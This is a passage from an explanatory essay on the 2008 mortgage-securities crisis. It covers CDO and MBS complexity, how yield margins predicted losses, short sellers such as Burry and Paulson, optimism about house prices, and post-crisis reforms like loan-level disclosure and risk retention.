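Securities backed by loans on offices, shops and other commercial property also grew more complex. Between 2001 and 2007, the typical pool tripled in size and the typical number of AAA tranches doubled. Furfine (2014), in *Complexity and Loan Performance*, studied about 40,000 loans in 334 of these deals and found that loans in more complex deals performed worse. Neither the price of the securities nor the share of risk the seller kept reflected the difference.

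Furfine studied the loans, while Ghent and colleagues studied the securities. Complicated rules for dividing payments among investors cannot make a property owner miss mortgage payments, so the most likely explanation is that sellers put worse loans into complex deals, either to hide them or to give investors more protection against them. The unchanged prices fit either motive, since investors should not demand a higher yield on a well-protected security.

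The commercial market also shows that complexity did not always lead to heavy losses. Brown, writing in a law journal, notes that this $800 billion market had seen no widespread defaults or evidence of fraud. Ghent and Valkanov's *Likely and Unlikely Reasons for Selection into Securitization* (2012) found that commercial mortgages that lenders had sold into securities were no more likely to default than ones they had kept. New issues of commercial MBS still fell from $230 billion in 2007 to less than $3 billion in 2009, according to Furfine's *Deal complexity, loan performance, and the pricing of commercial mortgage backed securities* (2011). Investors therefore abandoned this market too, even though its loans had held up much better than subprime ones.

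### Why some CDOs lost more than others

Nearly all CDOs from the last years of the boom did badly, so complexity can explain less of the difference in their losses. Cordell and colleagues compared the write-downs on 727 CDOs, controlling for each deal's contents, structure and year of issue. The average CDO held 137 assets, and one with 52 more (one standard deviation) lost about 3 percentage points more of its principal. The number of tranches made no clear difference.

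The year of issue mattered far more. A CDO from 2007 lost 47 points more than one from 1999 or 2000, after allowing for the types of assets each held. A CDO also lost about 3 points more for every 10-point increase in the share of its assets made up of other CDOs. Barnett-Hart reached a similar conclusion using a different sample of 735 CDOs, and attributed their poor performance mainly to low-quality mortgages from 2006 and 2007.

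These results cannot fully separate complexity from the other causes, because banks used more swaps and CDO tranches in the same years that the mortgages were worst. The number of assets is also a poor measure of what a buyer needed to understand, since two CDOs with 137 assets each could have very different numbers of layers beneath them.

Cordell and colleagues also compared the banks that arranged the deals. CDOs from Goldman Sachs and Deutsche Bank, which were betting against subprime mortgages, performed about as well as those from small dealers. If sellers had deliberately filled their CDOs with bad assets, these two banks might be expected to have arranged the worst deals. Citigroup's CDOs lost about 8 points more than the small dealers', and those from UBS and Bear Stearns did almost as badly, though the evidence for these two is weaker. All three banks also lost heavily on CDOs themselves,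 which suggests that they judged the assets poorly rather than successfully deceived buyers.

### What the extra yield was for

AAA tranches of MBS and CDOs generally paid more than corporate bonds with the same rating, and the capital rules made this extra yield especially attractive to banks. The floating-rate AAA tranches in the 727 CDOs paid an average of 0.44 percentage points above LIBOR, the borrowing rate of large banks, few of which were rated AAA. A AAA bond with Fitch's default rate should lose only about 0.01% a year, so expected losses would explain very little of that margin.

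Investors may have demanded the extra yield because they did not fully believe the ratings. They may also have wanted compensation for illiquidity, the difficulty of selling a security quickly at a fair price. Ghent and colleagues cite research showing that only about a fifth of private structured securities traded at all during the 21 months from May 2011. Trading was probably easier before the crisis, but an investor in a small tranche could never count on finding a buyer.

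Investors may also have wanted compensation for losses that would come at the worst time. Suppose there is a 2% chance of a severe recession, and investors value a dollar in that recession three times as highly as an average dollar, because their other investments will be doing badly. A corporate bond that has a 1% chance of becoming worthless, whatever happens to the economy, should sell for 1 cent per dollar less than a safe bond. A tranche that never fails outside severe recessions but becomes worthless in half of them also has a 1% chance of failing, but it should sell for 3 cents less than the safe bond.

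Both would receive the same rating, because ratings don't reflect when a loss happens. Senior tranches carry mostly this kind of risk, since pooling has removed most of the risk of unrelated losses.

On this view, AAA tranches could offer extra yield and still offer much too little. In *Economic Catastrophe Bonds* (2009), Coval and colleagues compared senior tranches tied to corporate debt with stock-market options that would lose money in similar conditions, and concluded that the tranches paid far too little. Collin-Dufresne, Goldstein and Yang (2012) disputed this, finding that a model that also matched the price of short-term credit risk could explain the tranche prices before the crisis. The debate concerns corporate debt, so it supports the general idea better than any particular estimate of how badly mortgage CDOs were priced.

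### What a high margin predicted

AAA securities with higher margins lost more than the others, which we would not expect if margins paid only for illiquidity. Cordell and colleagues found that each extra percentage point of margin on a AAA CDO tranche was associated with an additional write-down of about 16 points, after allowing for the tranche's cushion, contents and year. Over five years the investor would have earned 5 points of extra interest, less than a third of the extra loss. The riskier tranches therefore tended to pay more, but one disaster is not enough to tell whether their prices were fair beforehand.

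The same was true of AAA mortgage securities. In data from Ghent and colleagues, AAA securities that yielded 0.1 percentage points more were about 7 percentage points more likely to default. Below AAA, yields did not predict default.

Manuel Adelino's *Do Investors Rely Only on Ratings?* (2009) had found almost the reverse. Yields at issue predicted the performance of MBS rated below AAA but not that of AAA securities. The timing may explain the disagreement. In 2009, many lower-rated securities had not yet failed, so their performance still varied, while few AAA securities had got into serious trouble. By 2013, between 80% and 96% of the securities in each of the lower categories had defaulted, leaving little variation for yields to predict, and more than a third of the AAA securities had defaulted too.

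Investors also seem to have distrusted the ratings of deals from the biggest issuers. He, Qian and Strahan (2012) found in *Are All Ratings Created Equal?* that tranches from large issuers paid higher yields during the boom of 2004 to 2006 and later fell further in price. The extra yield on AAA securities may have been very small. In the data from Ghent and colleagues, a bank that managed $75 billion of deals in a year paid only about 0.02 percentage points more than one that managed $10 billion. AAA securities from larger managers in that data were not clearly more likely to default.

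### How far margins covered the losses

The extra layer in a CDO mattered much more than the complexity of an individual mortgage deal, judging by how long each security's margin would take to cover its losses. With a margin of 0.26% a year, a AAA mortgage security would take less than two years to earn back the 0.42% that subprime ones lost on average. With a margin of 0.44% a year, a senior AAA CDO tranche would take 125 years to earn back its average loss of 55%.

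Within the MBS market, complexity probably made AAA securities somewhat riskier in a way that investors did not notice, but it explains little of the money they lost. Repackaging BBB tranches was disastrous, mainly because it concentrated the risk of falling house prices in securities that the agencies rated AAA. Buyers could see part of the danger without analysing any mortgages, because they knew each tranche's margin before investing, and AAA tranches with higher margins tended to lose more.

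## Short sellers who did the analysis

A few investors studied subprime mortgages closely before the crash, and some made fortunes betting against them. They could justify much more research than someone earning a thin margin on a AAA security, because they stood to gain far more if they were right.

### Michael Burry and the prospectuses

Michael Burry, a former doctor, ran Scion Capital, a California hedge fund that managed $600 million at the end of 2004, according to the article *Scion Asset Management*. Burry (2011) said in his lecture *Missteps to Mayhem* that he taught himself about subprime lending from the regulatory filings for mortgage securities. Reading these filings took time but little money.

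By the summer of 2005, the filings showed that interest-only loans often made up more than 40% of a subprime pool, up from 10% a year earlier. In some pools, 40% of the loans were for second or holiday homes. Burry concluded that house prices now depended on ever easier credit and would fall once lenders could not relax their terms further. The low introductory rates on most of the riskiest new loans would expire by 2007, so he expected the crisis to begin by then.

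To short a bond, an investor normally borrows it, sells it and hopes to buy it back for less. This was nearly impossible with BBB tranches, which were small and hard to find, so Burry asked banks to sell him credit default swaps on them. At first none would. He also wanted a standard contract so he could later sell the protection to a different bank. Deutsche Bank agreed to the first trades in May 2005 and completed them in early June. Scion eventually bought protection on about $1.8 billion of mortgage securities and $6.6 billion of corporate debt, including debt of AIG and the mortgage lender Countrywide.

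Burry was selective about what he shorted. In Scion Capital's *Third Quarter Letter* (2006), he told investors that even at the height of the boom in 2005, he found most pools "totally unworthy as short candidates". He mostly chose BBB and BBB− tranches of 2005 deals and looked for roughly the worst 5% of loans. One analyst then monitored the pools while Burry spent nearly all his time on stocks.

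Scion compared the loans in serious trouble with the cushion beneath each tranche. At the end of September 2006, loans that were at least 60 days late, bankrupt, in foreclosure or repossessed came to 1.15 times the cushion for its BBB tranches and 1.47 times for its BBB− tranches. Burry called ratios above one significant, but they did not yet mean that the tranches would fail. If lenders lost 40% on each troubled loan, a rate within the recent range he reported, the losses would use up 46% of the BBB cushion and 59% of the BBB− cushion. Still, this simple calculation, which required no Monte Carlo simulation, showed the danger nine months before the mass downgrades.

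Burry may have been more selective than he needed to be. More than half of the BBB subprime tranches from the late boom defaulted, so bets against some of the bonds he rejected would probably have paid off too. He also told investors that 2005 deals were better to bet against than 2006 ones, although lending standards were still getting worse.

### John Paulson and flat house prices

John Paulson's hedge fund firm, Paulson & Co., became concerned in 2005 about weak lending standards, heavy borrowing by financial institutions and underpriced credit risk. Paulson (2008) explained this to Congress in *Statement of John Paulson*. The exhibits included loan delinquency data and the terms of a $2.5 billion subprime deal called ACE 2006-HE1. Like Burry, the firm bought credit default swaps, and it looked for pools with the features most likely to cause defaults.

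Loan data could be cheap. Steve Eisman, who bet against subprime securities at the investment firm FrontPoint, had paid $10,000 for access to a Moody's database when he was a stock analyst, according to *Memorandum for the Record* (Morain, 2010), the FCIC staff's notes of an interview with him. That was less than 1% of what one bank paid for a year of Intex.

Eisman found that 80–90% of borrowers with adjustable-rate subprime loans repaid early, usually by refinancing, while the rating agencies' models assumed 40–50%. Losses on the remaining loans were much higher than the models predicted. The loans therefore looked safe only as long as borrowers could refinance. When Eisman later bet against mortgage securities, he picked those with many loans from California and Florida and little proof of borrowers' incomes.

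Paulson's argument depended more directly on house prices. In a 2022 Bloomberg News interview, *John Paulson on Frothy US Housing Market*, he said that prices only had to stay flat or fall slightly for losses to wipe out the BBB tranches. The ACE deal shows why this was plausible. Ignoring spare interest, its BBB− tranche would start to lose money when losses on the pool passed 4.5% and would be worthless at about 5.6%, only slightly above the usual forecast of 3–5%.

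Paulson launched a fund for this bet in 2006 with $150 million, according to Wolinsky's *John Paulson's Testimony Before The Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission*. His firm had earned $15 billion from the trade by the end of 2007, according to *The Risk Arbitrageur*. Burry made more than $700 million for his remaining investors and $100 million for himself, according to the article *Michael Burry*.

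### What each side stood to gain

Paulson compared the bet to selling BBB bonds that paid 6% a year and putting the proceeds into US Treasury bonds that paid 5%. For each $100 of bonds, he would lose $1 a year, or $2 to $3 over the bond's likely life, and could make $100 if it defaulted. The $1 figure looks low, since the BBB tranche in the ACE deal paid 1.35% above LIBOR and the BBB− tranche paid 2.45%.

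The table compares the two sides of the market for $100 million of securities. It uses Hardie and MacKenzie's range of margins for AAA tranches and assumes that protection on a BBB tranche cost the same as the ACE tranche's margin.

| | Buyer of a AAA tranche | Buyer of protection on a BBB tranche |
|---|---|---|
| Each year | Earns $240,000 to $1.3 million | Pays $1.35 million |
| After three years without a loss | Has gained $720,000 to $3.9 million | Has lost about $4 million |
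| If the tranche becomes worthless | Loses up to $100 million | Gains up to $100 million, less premiums |
| Time for research | Often hours | Months |

On these terms, buying protection for three years is worthwhile if the tranche has more than about a 4% chance of becoming worthless. An investor who researched the tranche and estimated the chance at 50% would expect to gain about $46 million, enough to pay for Intex for 30 years.

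Short sellers also had more time because, as Hardie and MacKenzie point out, a chance to bet against these securities was unlikely to disappear within hours. Scion bought its credit derivatives over about a year.

But a AAA buyer who discovered the truth could stop buying. A large bank could have used the same research to avoid its own CDOs and to bet against BBB tranches. According to Burry, Goldman Sachs began moving to his side of the trade in December 2006. The thin margin on AAA securities therefore limited the research budget only for investors who could not bet against the market or never considered it. UBS could have bet against the market, so it did not have the excuse that a money market fund had.

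### Why most of them left CDOs alone

The best-known short sellers mostly bet against MBS, although betting against CDOs would have paid more. Hardie and MacKenzie suggest that CDOs may have been too difficult even for these investors to analyze. If protection on the senior AAA tranches of CDOs cost the same as their average margin, each dollar of annual premium would have bought about $125 of compensation for an average loss, compared with at most $74 for the BBB tranche in the ACE deal.

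Short sellers had other reasons to prefer MBS. BBB tranches would fail long before the top of a CDO, which mattered to anyone paying premiums while they waited. Burry also thought one-off contracts carried too much risk.

Eisman bet against CDOs, sometimes with very little analysis. In late August 2007, Goldman offered him protection on a complicated CDO of commercial mortgage securities, and he bought $30 million of protection at 1.95% a year. About six weeks later, he asked Goldman to explain the deal because his team "didn't really understand what the hell the thing was", according to Morain. He told the FCIC that the trade was highly profitable.

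The short sellers' profits are therefore poor evidence that anyone could value a CDO accurately, but they show that a buyer could have learned enough to stay away. Someone considering a AAA tranche of a CDO could have read the same filings as Burry and asked what would happen to its BBB bonds if house prices stopped rising. Answering that question did not require a model of the whole CDO.

### The cost of being early

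Scion's oldest fund lost 17.36% in the first nine months of 2006, almost all of it on credit default swaps, while the S&P 500 returned 8.53%. Even protection that looked cheap for a single bond could be expensive across a whole fund. If protection were priced at the margins on the ACE deal's BBB and BBB− tranches, covering $1.8 billion would cost $24 million to $44 million a year, or 4–7% of the $600 million Scion had managed at the end of 2004.

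Many of Burry's investors demanded their money back. He put the mortgage swaps in a "side pocket", a separate account they could not withdraw from, and considered closing the fund in December 2006. Instead, he sold off his protection on billions of dollars of corporate debt, often for less than $1 million per $1 billion of debt. He estimated these sales cost the fund billions in possible gains.

If Burry had closed the fund that December, his mortgage research would have been just as good, but hardly anyone would have heard of it. Investors who ran out of money or patience were less likely to give lectures or testify, so the famous cases probably make this kind of research look more reliably profitable than it was. One of Eisman's colleagues told the rating agencies in 2003 or 2004 that their models were wrong. Anyone who had bet on this immediately would have paid premiums for years, because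 refinancing kept losses below expectations until 2005.

Success also affects how people remember their predictions. In his 2011 lecture, Burry said he had seen "financial Armageddon looming", but in the 2006 letter he assured investors that "we are not betting on housing Armageddon". The letter is better evidence of what he told them at the time, though his swaps on AIG and Countrywide suggest that he expected the trouble to spread beyond mortgages.

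### Why prices moved so late

Until 2005, investors who thought subprime bonds were overpriced could refuse to buy them but had almost no way to bet against them. The bonds' prices therefore mostly reflected the views of people who wanted to own them.

Swaps let pessimists bet against the market, but they also attracted investors looking for income. Burry says synthetic CDOs and the ABX index kept protection cheap in 2006 by making it easy to collect premiums without much analysis. Protection kept getting cheaper that year even as house prices fell and subprime borrowers missed more payments.

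The short sellers also paid premiums to synthetic CDOs, so their bets could help banks create more of the securities that later failed. Naked Capitalism's *Paulson Denies Culpability in Crisis, Yet Even Bear Turned Down His Deals* (2011) objects to treating the short sellers as heroes for a related reason. It argues that such large profits from bad loans must have affected the market.

The banks that sold Scion its swaps also set the swaps' daily value. Burry had agreed to this to reassure his investors, but later compared it to letting a short seller value the stock he had sold you. He accuses Goldman of keeping the price of protection low in early 2007 so that it could buy more, and quotes an email in which a Goldman executive wrote, "We should start killing the shorts in the street". Burry had lost money on these valuations, so he is not a neutral witness, but the email came from a Senate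 investigation.

The market as a whole moved earlier than Burry suggests. He dates the start of the lasting rise in the price of protection to late June 2007, but the ABX indices for BBB securities had already fallen well below face value by the end of March. His swaps were mostly on older bonds, which may have moved later.

Some of the short sellers' knowledge reached the banks. Paulson told Bloomberg News that he had made it very clear to the banks he traded with that he thought the mortgages were very poor. Most of the banks seem not to have believed him. Eisman told the FCIC that Deutsche Bank and Goldman had not shared his low opinion of the CDOs he bet against, and that "everyone thought it was gold".

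Short sellers also had little reason to publicise their research before they had finished buying. When Burry tried to raise money for a separate fund in the summer of 2005, the institutions he approached made the bet themselves. Eisman explained his views to about 500 people on a conference call on 17 July 2007 because he wanted "the whole world to know". By then, the agencies had been downgrading subprime securities in bulk for a week.

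## Shared optimism about house prices as a rival explanation

The people who bought mortgage securities may have lost money mainly because they expected house prices to keep rising. Foote, Gerardi and Willen argue in *Why Did So Many People Make So Many Ex Post Bad Decisions?* (2012) that borrowers, lenders, banks and investors all shared this belief, and that it explains the crisis better than complexity or bad incentives do. A lender who expects a house to gain value has little reason to worry about the borrower's income, because selling the house would cover the debt. If they are right, easier checking would have changed few decisions, because buyers would have used the same optimistic forecast in a better analysis.

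Many of the practices that critics blame for the crisis were also old. Companies that made mortgages to sell them had nearly 60% of the market by 1995. In 1990, Fannie Mae reported that 30–35% of the loans it insured had little or no documentation. By 1996, a third of new mortgages in California were option ARMs, which let borrowers pay less than the interest due and add the rest to their debt. These practices alone cannot explain why the boom came when it did. But optimism doesn't explain the timing either, and Foote and colleagues admit that economists do not know why bubbles begin.

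### Five scenarios from Lehman Brothers

In August 2005, Lehman Brothers analysts estimated how much a pool of new subprime loans would lose under each of five paths for house prices. They also gave each path a probability.

| Scenario | House prices | Probability | Loss on the pool |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aggressive | Rise 11% a year | 15% | 1.4% |
| Modestly aggressive | Rise 8% a year | 15% | 3.2% |
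| Base | Growth slows to 5% a year by the end of 2005 | 50% | 5.6% |
| Pessimistic | Flat for three years, then rise 5% a year | 15% | 11.1% |
| Meltdown | Fall 5% a year for three years, then rise 5% a year | 5% | 17.1% |

The expected loss, weighted by these probabilities, was 6.0%. Prices actually fell somewhat further than in the meltdown scenario, and by 2012 the forecast loss on similar pools was about 22%. Lehman's analysts had therefore judged the effect of falling prices fairly well.

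One crash cannot prove that Lehman's 5% probability of a crash was too low, but its other probabilities also look optimistic. Lehman gave an 80% chance that house prices would grow by at least 5% a year, whereas American house prices had risen by less than 1% a year after inflation between 1890 and 2004.

### Forecasting a fall from rising prices

Lehman was not unusual. In *Making Sense of the Subprime Crisis*, Gerardi, Lehnert and colleagues (2008) read reports that five large banks published between 2004 and 2006. Gerardi and Willen co-wrote both papers, so the two are not independent. The banks had almost no data on how subprime loans performed when house prices fell, but they could compare cities where prices had risen by different amounts. In Greeley, Colorado, where prices had risen 6% since the loans began, 20% of borrowers were behind on their payments, compared with 2% in Bakersfield,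 California, where prices had risen 88%.

JPMorgan's analysts drew a curve through comparisons of this kind. Gerardi and colleagues later extended it to a 20% fall in prices, which gave a delinquency rate of 35% and losses of 4% by May 2008. The actual figures were 39% and 4.27%. The analysts had not made this forecast themselves, and most of them thought a national fall of 20% was impossible. In December 2006, JPMorgan reported "early stabilization signs" in house prices. Its updates stayed hopeful until November 2007, when the title of one update began with "UGLY!"

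S&P did worse at judging the effect of a fall in house prices. In September 2005 it tested a 30% drop for half of a pool and a 10% drop for the rest. It predicted losses of 5.8% and no harm to any investment-grade tranche. Analysts at one of the banks predicted more than twice that loss in the same scenario.

In a comment published with the paper, the economist Deborah Lucas suggests that S&P understood how falling house prices would affect each mortgage but underestimated how much mortgages would default together. This may be true of its tranche ratings, but it cannot explain the 5.8%, because once a scenario sets the path of house prices, correlation between the loans does not change the pool's average loss.

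Lucas also doubts that the banks' reports show what anyone believed. Banks used research to sell securities, and predicting a housing crash would have meant telling clients not to buy. She thinks many investors saw the danger and took the risk anyway. How bankers used their own money is better evidence of what they believed than the research they published.

### The homes of securitization managers

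A banker who expected a housing crash could have sold his house and rented, or at least put off buying a bigger one. In *Wall Street and the Housing Bubble*, Cheng, Raina and Xiong (2014) searched the property records of about 400 mid-level securitization managers for such decisions. They compared them with stock analysts who did not follow homebuilders and with lawyers who did not specialise in property.

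The average manager neither sold in time nor bought cautiously between 2004 and 2006, and some groups aggressively increased their exposure to housing. In a preliminary 2012 draft, Cheng and colleagues also reported that real estate lawyers did better with their own homes than the managers did. Working in securitization therefore seems to have given people no special insight into house prices.

The result is evidence against the view that Wall Street knowingly sold securities that were about to collapse. It is weaker evidence on whether the loans were bad. A manager could know that lenders had stopped checking incomes and still buy a holiday home, if he thought that rising prices would protect the lenders. Cheng and colleagues allow for this in their working paper, writing that even if securitization led to careless lending, the average manager did not expect it to cause trouble in the wider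 housing market. The study also covers mid-level managers, who may have known less than the traders choosing the loans.

### Did lenders check borrowers less carefully?

Some economists put more weight on incentives. Calomiris (2008) blames a conflict of interest between asset managers, who chose the securities, and the clients whose money they were investing. Others looked for one earlier, when lenders made loans that they expected to sell.

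In *Did Securitization Lead to Lax Screening?* (2008), Benjamin Keys, Tanmoy Mukherjee, Amit Seru and Vikrant Vig tested whether lenders took less care over loans they could easily sell. Lenders could sell a loan with little documentation more easily if the borrower's FICO score was at least 620. Borrowers with scores of 619 and 621 are almost equally creditworthy, so their loans should default at almost the same rate. Keys and colleagues found that loans just above 620 defaulted about 10–25% more often than those just below, and concluded that lenders had screened them less carefully.

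Ryan Bubb and Alex Kaufman disputed this reading of the cutoff. They argued that the cutoff came from guidelines in which Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac told lenders to look harder at applicants below 620, and that lenders followed these guidelines whether or not they planned to sell the loans. In their data, defaults jumped at 620 even where the share of loans sold did not. If so, the jump shows that careful screening reduces defaults, but not that securitization made lenders careless. Keys, Seru and Vig replied that lenders could sell loans above the cutoff sooner, so the incentive to screen differed even where the share sold was the same.

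Even if Keys and colleagues are right, the effect they describe is too small to explain the crisis. Gerardi and colleagues found that the average subprime loan made in 2006 defaulted more often than the riskiest category of loans made in 2004.

They also tried to measure how many of the foreclosures came from changes in house prices. Using records of Massachusetts homeowners from 2000 to 2004, they estimated how foreclosures depend on the owner's equity, then applied that estimate to later house prices. The model accounted for about 85% of the foreclosures among subprime buyers from 2004, but only 63% among those from 2005. The remaining 37% for the 2005 buyers could mean that lenders' standards had slipped in ways the data did not show, an explanation that Demyanyk and van Hemert favour. Misreported loans might account for part of it. The model might also be wrong about how owners behave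 when they owe more than the house is worth.

The percentages also depend heavily on the model's data. When Gerardi and colleagues included the 1990s, when Massachusetts prices had fallen, the model explained only a third of the 2005 foreclosures. In another published comment, Nicholas Souleles adds that weak standards do more harm in combination, such as a low credit score with no proof of income. The paper tests only a few such combinations, so it may understate the role of bad lending.

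### What each explanation predicts

The explanations differ in what they imply about losses, insiders, simple products and data.

| | Shared optimism | Insiders exploiting buyers | Securities too costly to check | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who lost money? | Anyone exposed to house prices | Mostly outside buyers | Holders of the most layered securities | The arranging banks lost heavily, and CDOs did far worse than AAA MBS |
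| Did insiders sell? | No | Yes | No, if they could not check either | Managers kept buying homes and banks kept super-seniors, but Goldman bet against subprime |
| Did simple products fail? | Yes | Less often | Less often | Fixed-rate mortgages failed in large numbers, but AAA MBS mostly paid |
| Would loan data have changed decisions? | Rarely | Yes | Only for buyers who could afford to use them | Investors could get the data, and a few short sellers acted on them |

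The first two rows are strong evidence against the idea that insiders generally exploited buyers, despite cases such as Abacus. They help much less to decide between optimism and unchecked complexity as explanations, because a bank that had not examined its own CDOs would have kept them either way.

Simple mortgages and simple securities gave different results. According to Foote and colleagues, 84% of the borrowers who lost their homes between 2007 and 2010 had the same monthly payment when they first fell behind as when they took out the loan, although critics often blame loans that became unaffordable when a low introductory rate rose. Fixed-rate mortgages made up 59% of foreclosures. Among subprime loans made from 2005 to 2007, 48% of the fixed-rate ones fell at least 90 days behind, compared with 53% of those whose rate could change after two years. Borrowers therefore defaulted even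 without a confusing mortgage contract, but among AAA securities, the extra layer in a CDO made a very large difference.

Foote and colleagues think better loan data would not have helped, because investors already had plenty. Sellers labelled the loans for which they had not verified the borrower's income. Investors bought many more of these loans, although distrust of lenders should have led them to buy none. This suggests that they expected rising house prices to make up for the missing information about income.

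This argument assumes that buyers examined the information they had about the loans. A buyer who relied on a AAA rating might never have thought about how the lender had checked borrowers' incomes. Foote and colleagues themselves quote the journalist Michael Lewis, who wrote that Michael Burry was probably the only investor to do an ordinary credit analysis of the loans. If that is even roughly true, most investors were not using the information they had.

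### Why optimism could not justify a AAA CDO

We can also use Lehman's scenarios to test whether optimism was enough to justify buying a CDO. The average AAA tranche of a subprime MBS had a cushion of 23%, more than the 17.1% loss in the meltdown scenario. Someone who accepted Lehman's forecast could reasonably have bought a typical AAA tranche.

A CDO built from BBB tranches was exposed to both of Lehman's bad scenarios, which together had a probability of 20%. In both, losses exceeded 8%, which was enough to wipe out the BBB tranches in most subprime pools. Spare interest might have saved some of those tranches in the milder scenario, so a more cautious estimate counts only the meltdown, which had a probability of 5%. That is still about 26 times the ten-year default rate of a AAA corporate bond.

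The margin did not cover this risk either. Senior AAA tranches of CDOs paid 0.44% a year above LIBOR, or 2.2% over five years. If the meltdown scenario had caused the 55% loss these tranches suffered on average, a 5% chance of it would have meant an expected loss of 2.75%. If both bad scenarios had caused that loss, the expected loss would have been 11%.

So a buyer could have shared all of Lehman's optimism and still had good reason to refuse a AAA CDO. The calculation takes a few minutes, but it requires connecting a forecast for mortgage losses with the contents of a CDO, and at the banks different departments often handled the two. In September 2005, UBS's mortgage analysts gave a presentation on subprime securities subtitled "Its (Almost) All About Home Prices". They published reports showing that even a small fall in prices would wipe out BBB tranches, while UBS went on creating and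 buying CDOs made from those tranches.

Foote and colleagues call the gap in performance between MBS and CDOs one of the great puzzles of the crisis. They accept that bad incentives and poor communication may explain it, but place the problem "between different floors of the same Wall Street firm" rather than between banks and investors. They doubt that the issuer-pays system was responsible, because sellers paid for the ratings of both. But payment by sellers can do more harm where the rating method is weaker, and the agencies' method was much weaker for CDOs than for MBS.

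### How unchecked securities protected the belief

Optimism about house prices and failure to examine the securities reinforced each other. People who expected prices to rise saw little point in studying what would happen if they fell. Because CDO buyers did not study this, they kept paying for BBB tranches as if the danger were remote, which helped lenders keep offering cheap mortgages. Gerardi and colleagues note that if investors had expected the defaults, they would have demanded higher returns and bigger cushions against losses, and borrowers would have found credit harder to get.

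The specialists who bought BBB tranches before CDOs took over might have questioned a forecast like Lehman's. They could have objected without predicting the crash, just by deciding that a 20% chance of ruin was too high for the interest on offer. Once CDOs were buying nearly all of these tranches, the specialists' doubts no longer affected the price.

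## Reforms after 2008 and what they changed

Most of the American reforms came from the Dodd-Frank Act of 2010, and many of the European Union's came from the Securitisation Regulation, which applied from 2019. These laws gave buyers more information and made many sellers keep some of the risk. European investors also had to carry out a list of checks, and American regulators stopped relying on ratings.

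### Loan data for buyers

The SEC's Regulation AB II, adopted in 2014, requires anyone selling a publicly registered MBS to publish standardized data on every loan. National Law Review's *SEC Requests Comment on RMBS and Harmonization of the "Asset-Backed Security" Definition* (2025) reports that this can mean up to 270 data points per mortgage, so a pool the size of the 2006 Citigroup deal could require about 1.2 million. Sellers must also file a preliminary prospectus at least three business days before the first sale, whereas during the boom banks often sold a whole deal in under four hours.

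No one has made a registered offering of residential MBS since the SEC adopted these rules, according to Dechert's *SEC Solicits Input on RMBS Disclosure and Registration Requirements* (2025). Private sellers have avoided the rules by using exemptions from registration, mainly Rule 144A, which covers sales to large institutions. In 2010 the SEC proposed requiring similar data in private deals, but it left that requirement out of the final rule.

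In September 2025 the SEC published 39 questions about changing the rules, including whether to amend the loan data requirements. Privacy is one difficulty because some of the data are sensitive, and the SEC had already designed certain requirements to make borrowers harder to identify (SEC, 2025). The SEC also asked for similar advice in October 2019, but that effort stalled (*Concept Release on RMBS Disclosures and ABS Definition*, 2025). The same article dates the last public offering to 2013, before the new rules existed, so the rules can't be the only reason the public market disappeared.

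Another American rule from 2014 does apply to private deals. If a bank hires a firm like Clayton to review the loans behind a rated security, the bank must publish the findings at least five business days before the first sale. Under this rule, buyers in 2006 would have learned how many of the sampled loans had failed the review and had a week to ask what the bank had done about the loans outside the sample.

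### What happened when lenders had to publish

Europe started publishing loan data before the Securitisation Regulation. From 2013, banks that wanted to borrow from the European Central Bank against securitized mortgages or small-business loans had to give it standardized data on each loan. In *Enhancing Loan Quality through Transparency* (2017), Ertan, Loumioti and Wittenberg-Moerman compared securitized loans that banks had made before and after the requirement. The later loans defaulted less often and lost less money when they did default, and the improvement was larger at banks that reported in more detail.

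Lenders seem to have become more careful because somebody might look at the data, which could help even buyers who never open it. But the European economy was also changing during these years, and comparing loans made at different times can't completely separate its effect from that of publication. The larger improvement at banks that reported more is better evidence for the effect of publication.

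In *Asset-Level Transparency and the (E)valuation of Asset-Backed Securities* (2022), Neilson, Ryan, Wang and Xie compared securities subject to the American rule with others, before and after the rule took effect in November 2016. They concluded that loan data helped the market judge credit risk. Since there were no new registered home-loan deals, the evidence is mostly about simpler products such as car loans. A car loan lasts a few years, and its risk depends much less on house prices.

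### Making the seller keep 5%

Dodd-Frank also introduced risk retention, which requires the seller to keep at least 5% of a securitization's credit risk. The seller can keep 5% of every tranche (a vertical share), a first-loss piece worth 5% of the deal, or a combination of the two. The table shows how much the seller would lose on a $1 billion mortgage pool. It measures the first-loss piece by face value for simplicity, although the American rule uses market value.

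| Loss on the pool | Seller keeps 5% of every tranche | Seller keeps the first-loss 5% |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | $0.5 million | $10 million |
| 4% | $2 million | $40 million |
| 10% | $5 million | $50 million |
| 22% | $11 million | $50 million |

The vertical share does little to discourage cheating. A bank that slips a worthless $200,000 loan into the pool passes $190,000 of the loss to investors and bears only $10,000. A bank with the first-loss piece would bear the whole $200,000, unless other losses had already used up the piece.

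Many mortgages are exempt from the requirement because it does not apply to pools made up entirely of qualified mortgages, a category from consumer protection law that rules out features such as interest-only payments. In 2011 regulators proposed that exempt loans should also have a 20% deposit, but they dropped the idea. The exemption therefore excludes confusing loans more effectively than it excludes loans vulnerable to falling house prices, which in the crisis included many simple fixed-rate mortgages.

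In 2018 a federal appeals court ruled that the law can't require another large group of sellers, the managers of "open-market" collateralized loan obligations (CLOs), to retain the risk. A CLO is a CDO made from loans to companies. The manager of an open-market CLO picks loans that others have made and arranges for the CLO to buy them. The court reasoned that these managers never own or transfer the loans. Managers of mortgage CDOs often chose assets in much the same way.

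The best evidence on the effects of retention comes from commercial mortgages. Craig Furfine, who had earlier found that loans in complex commercial deals performed worse, studied the rule in *The Impact of Risk Retention Regulation on the Underwriting of Securitized Mortgages* (2020). He compared loans made before and after the rule, using loans it did not affect to account for other changes in the market. After the rule, borrowers borrowed less relative to the value of their property and had more income relative to their payments, but they paid markedly higher interest rates. Retention therefore seems to have made the loans safer but more expensive for borrowers.

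Flynn, Ghent and Tchistyi looked at which share sellers chose to keep in *Informational Efficiency in Securitization after Dodd-Frank* (2020). A seller with good loans loses less by keeping the first-loss piece than a seller with bad ones, so investors can infer something about the loans from the seller's choice. They found support for this in commercial deals. Buyers get this information without examining any loans, so letting sellers choose is more useful than it appears in the table.

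Requiring sellers to keep some of the risk does little to correct a mistake they share with buyers. UBS and Citigroup kept large amounts of their own CDOs before 2008, and this did not make them study the super-senior tranches. A retention rule might have discouraged lenders from making loans they knew were bad, but it would not have corrected a bank's belief that those tranches were safe.

### What European buyers must check

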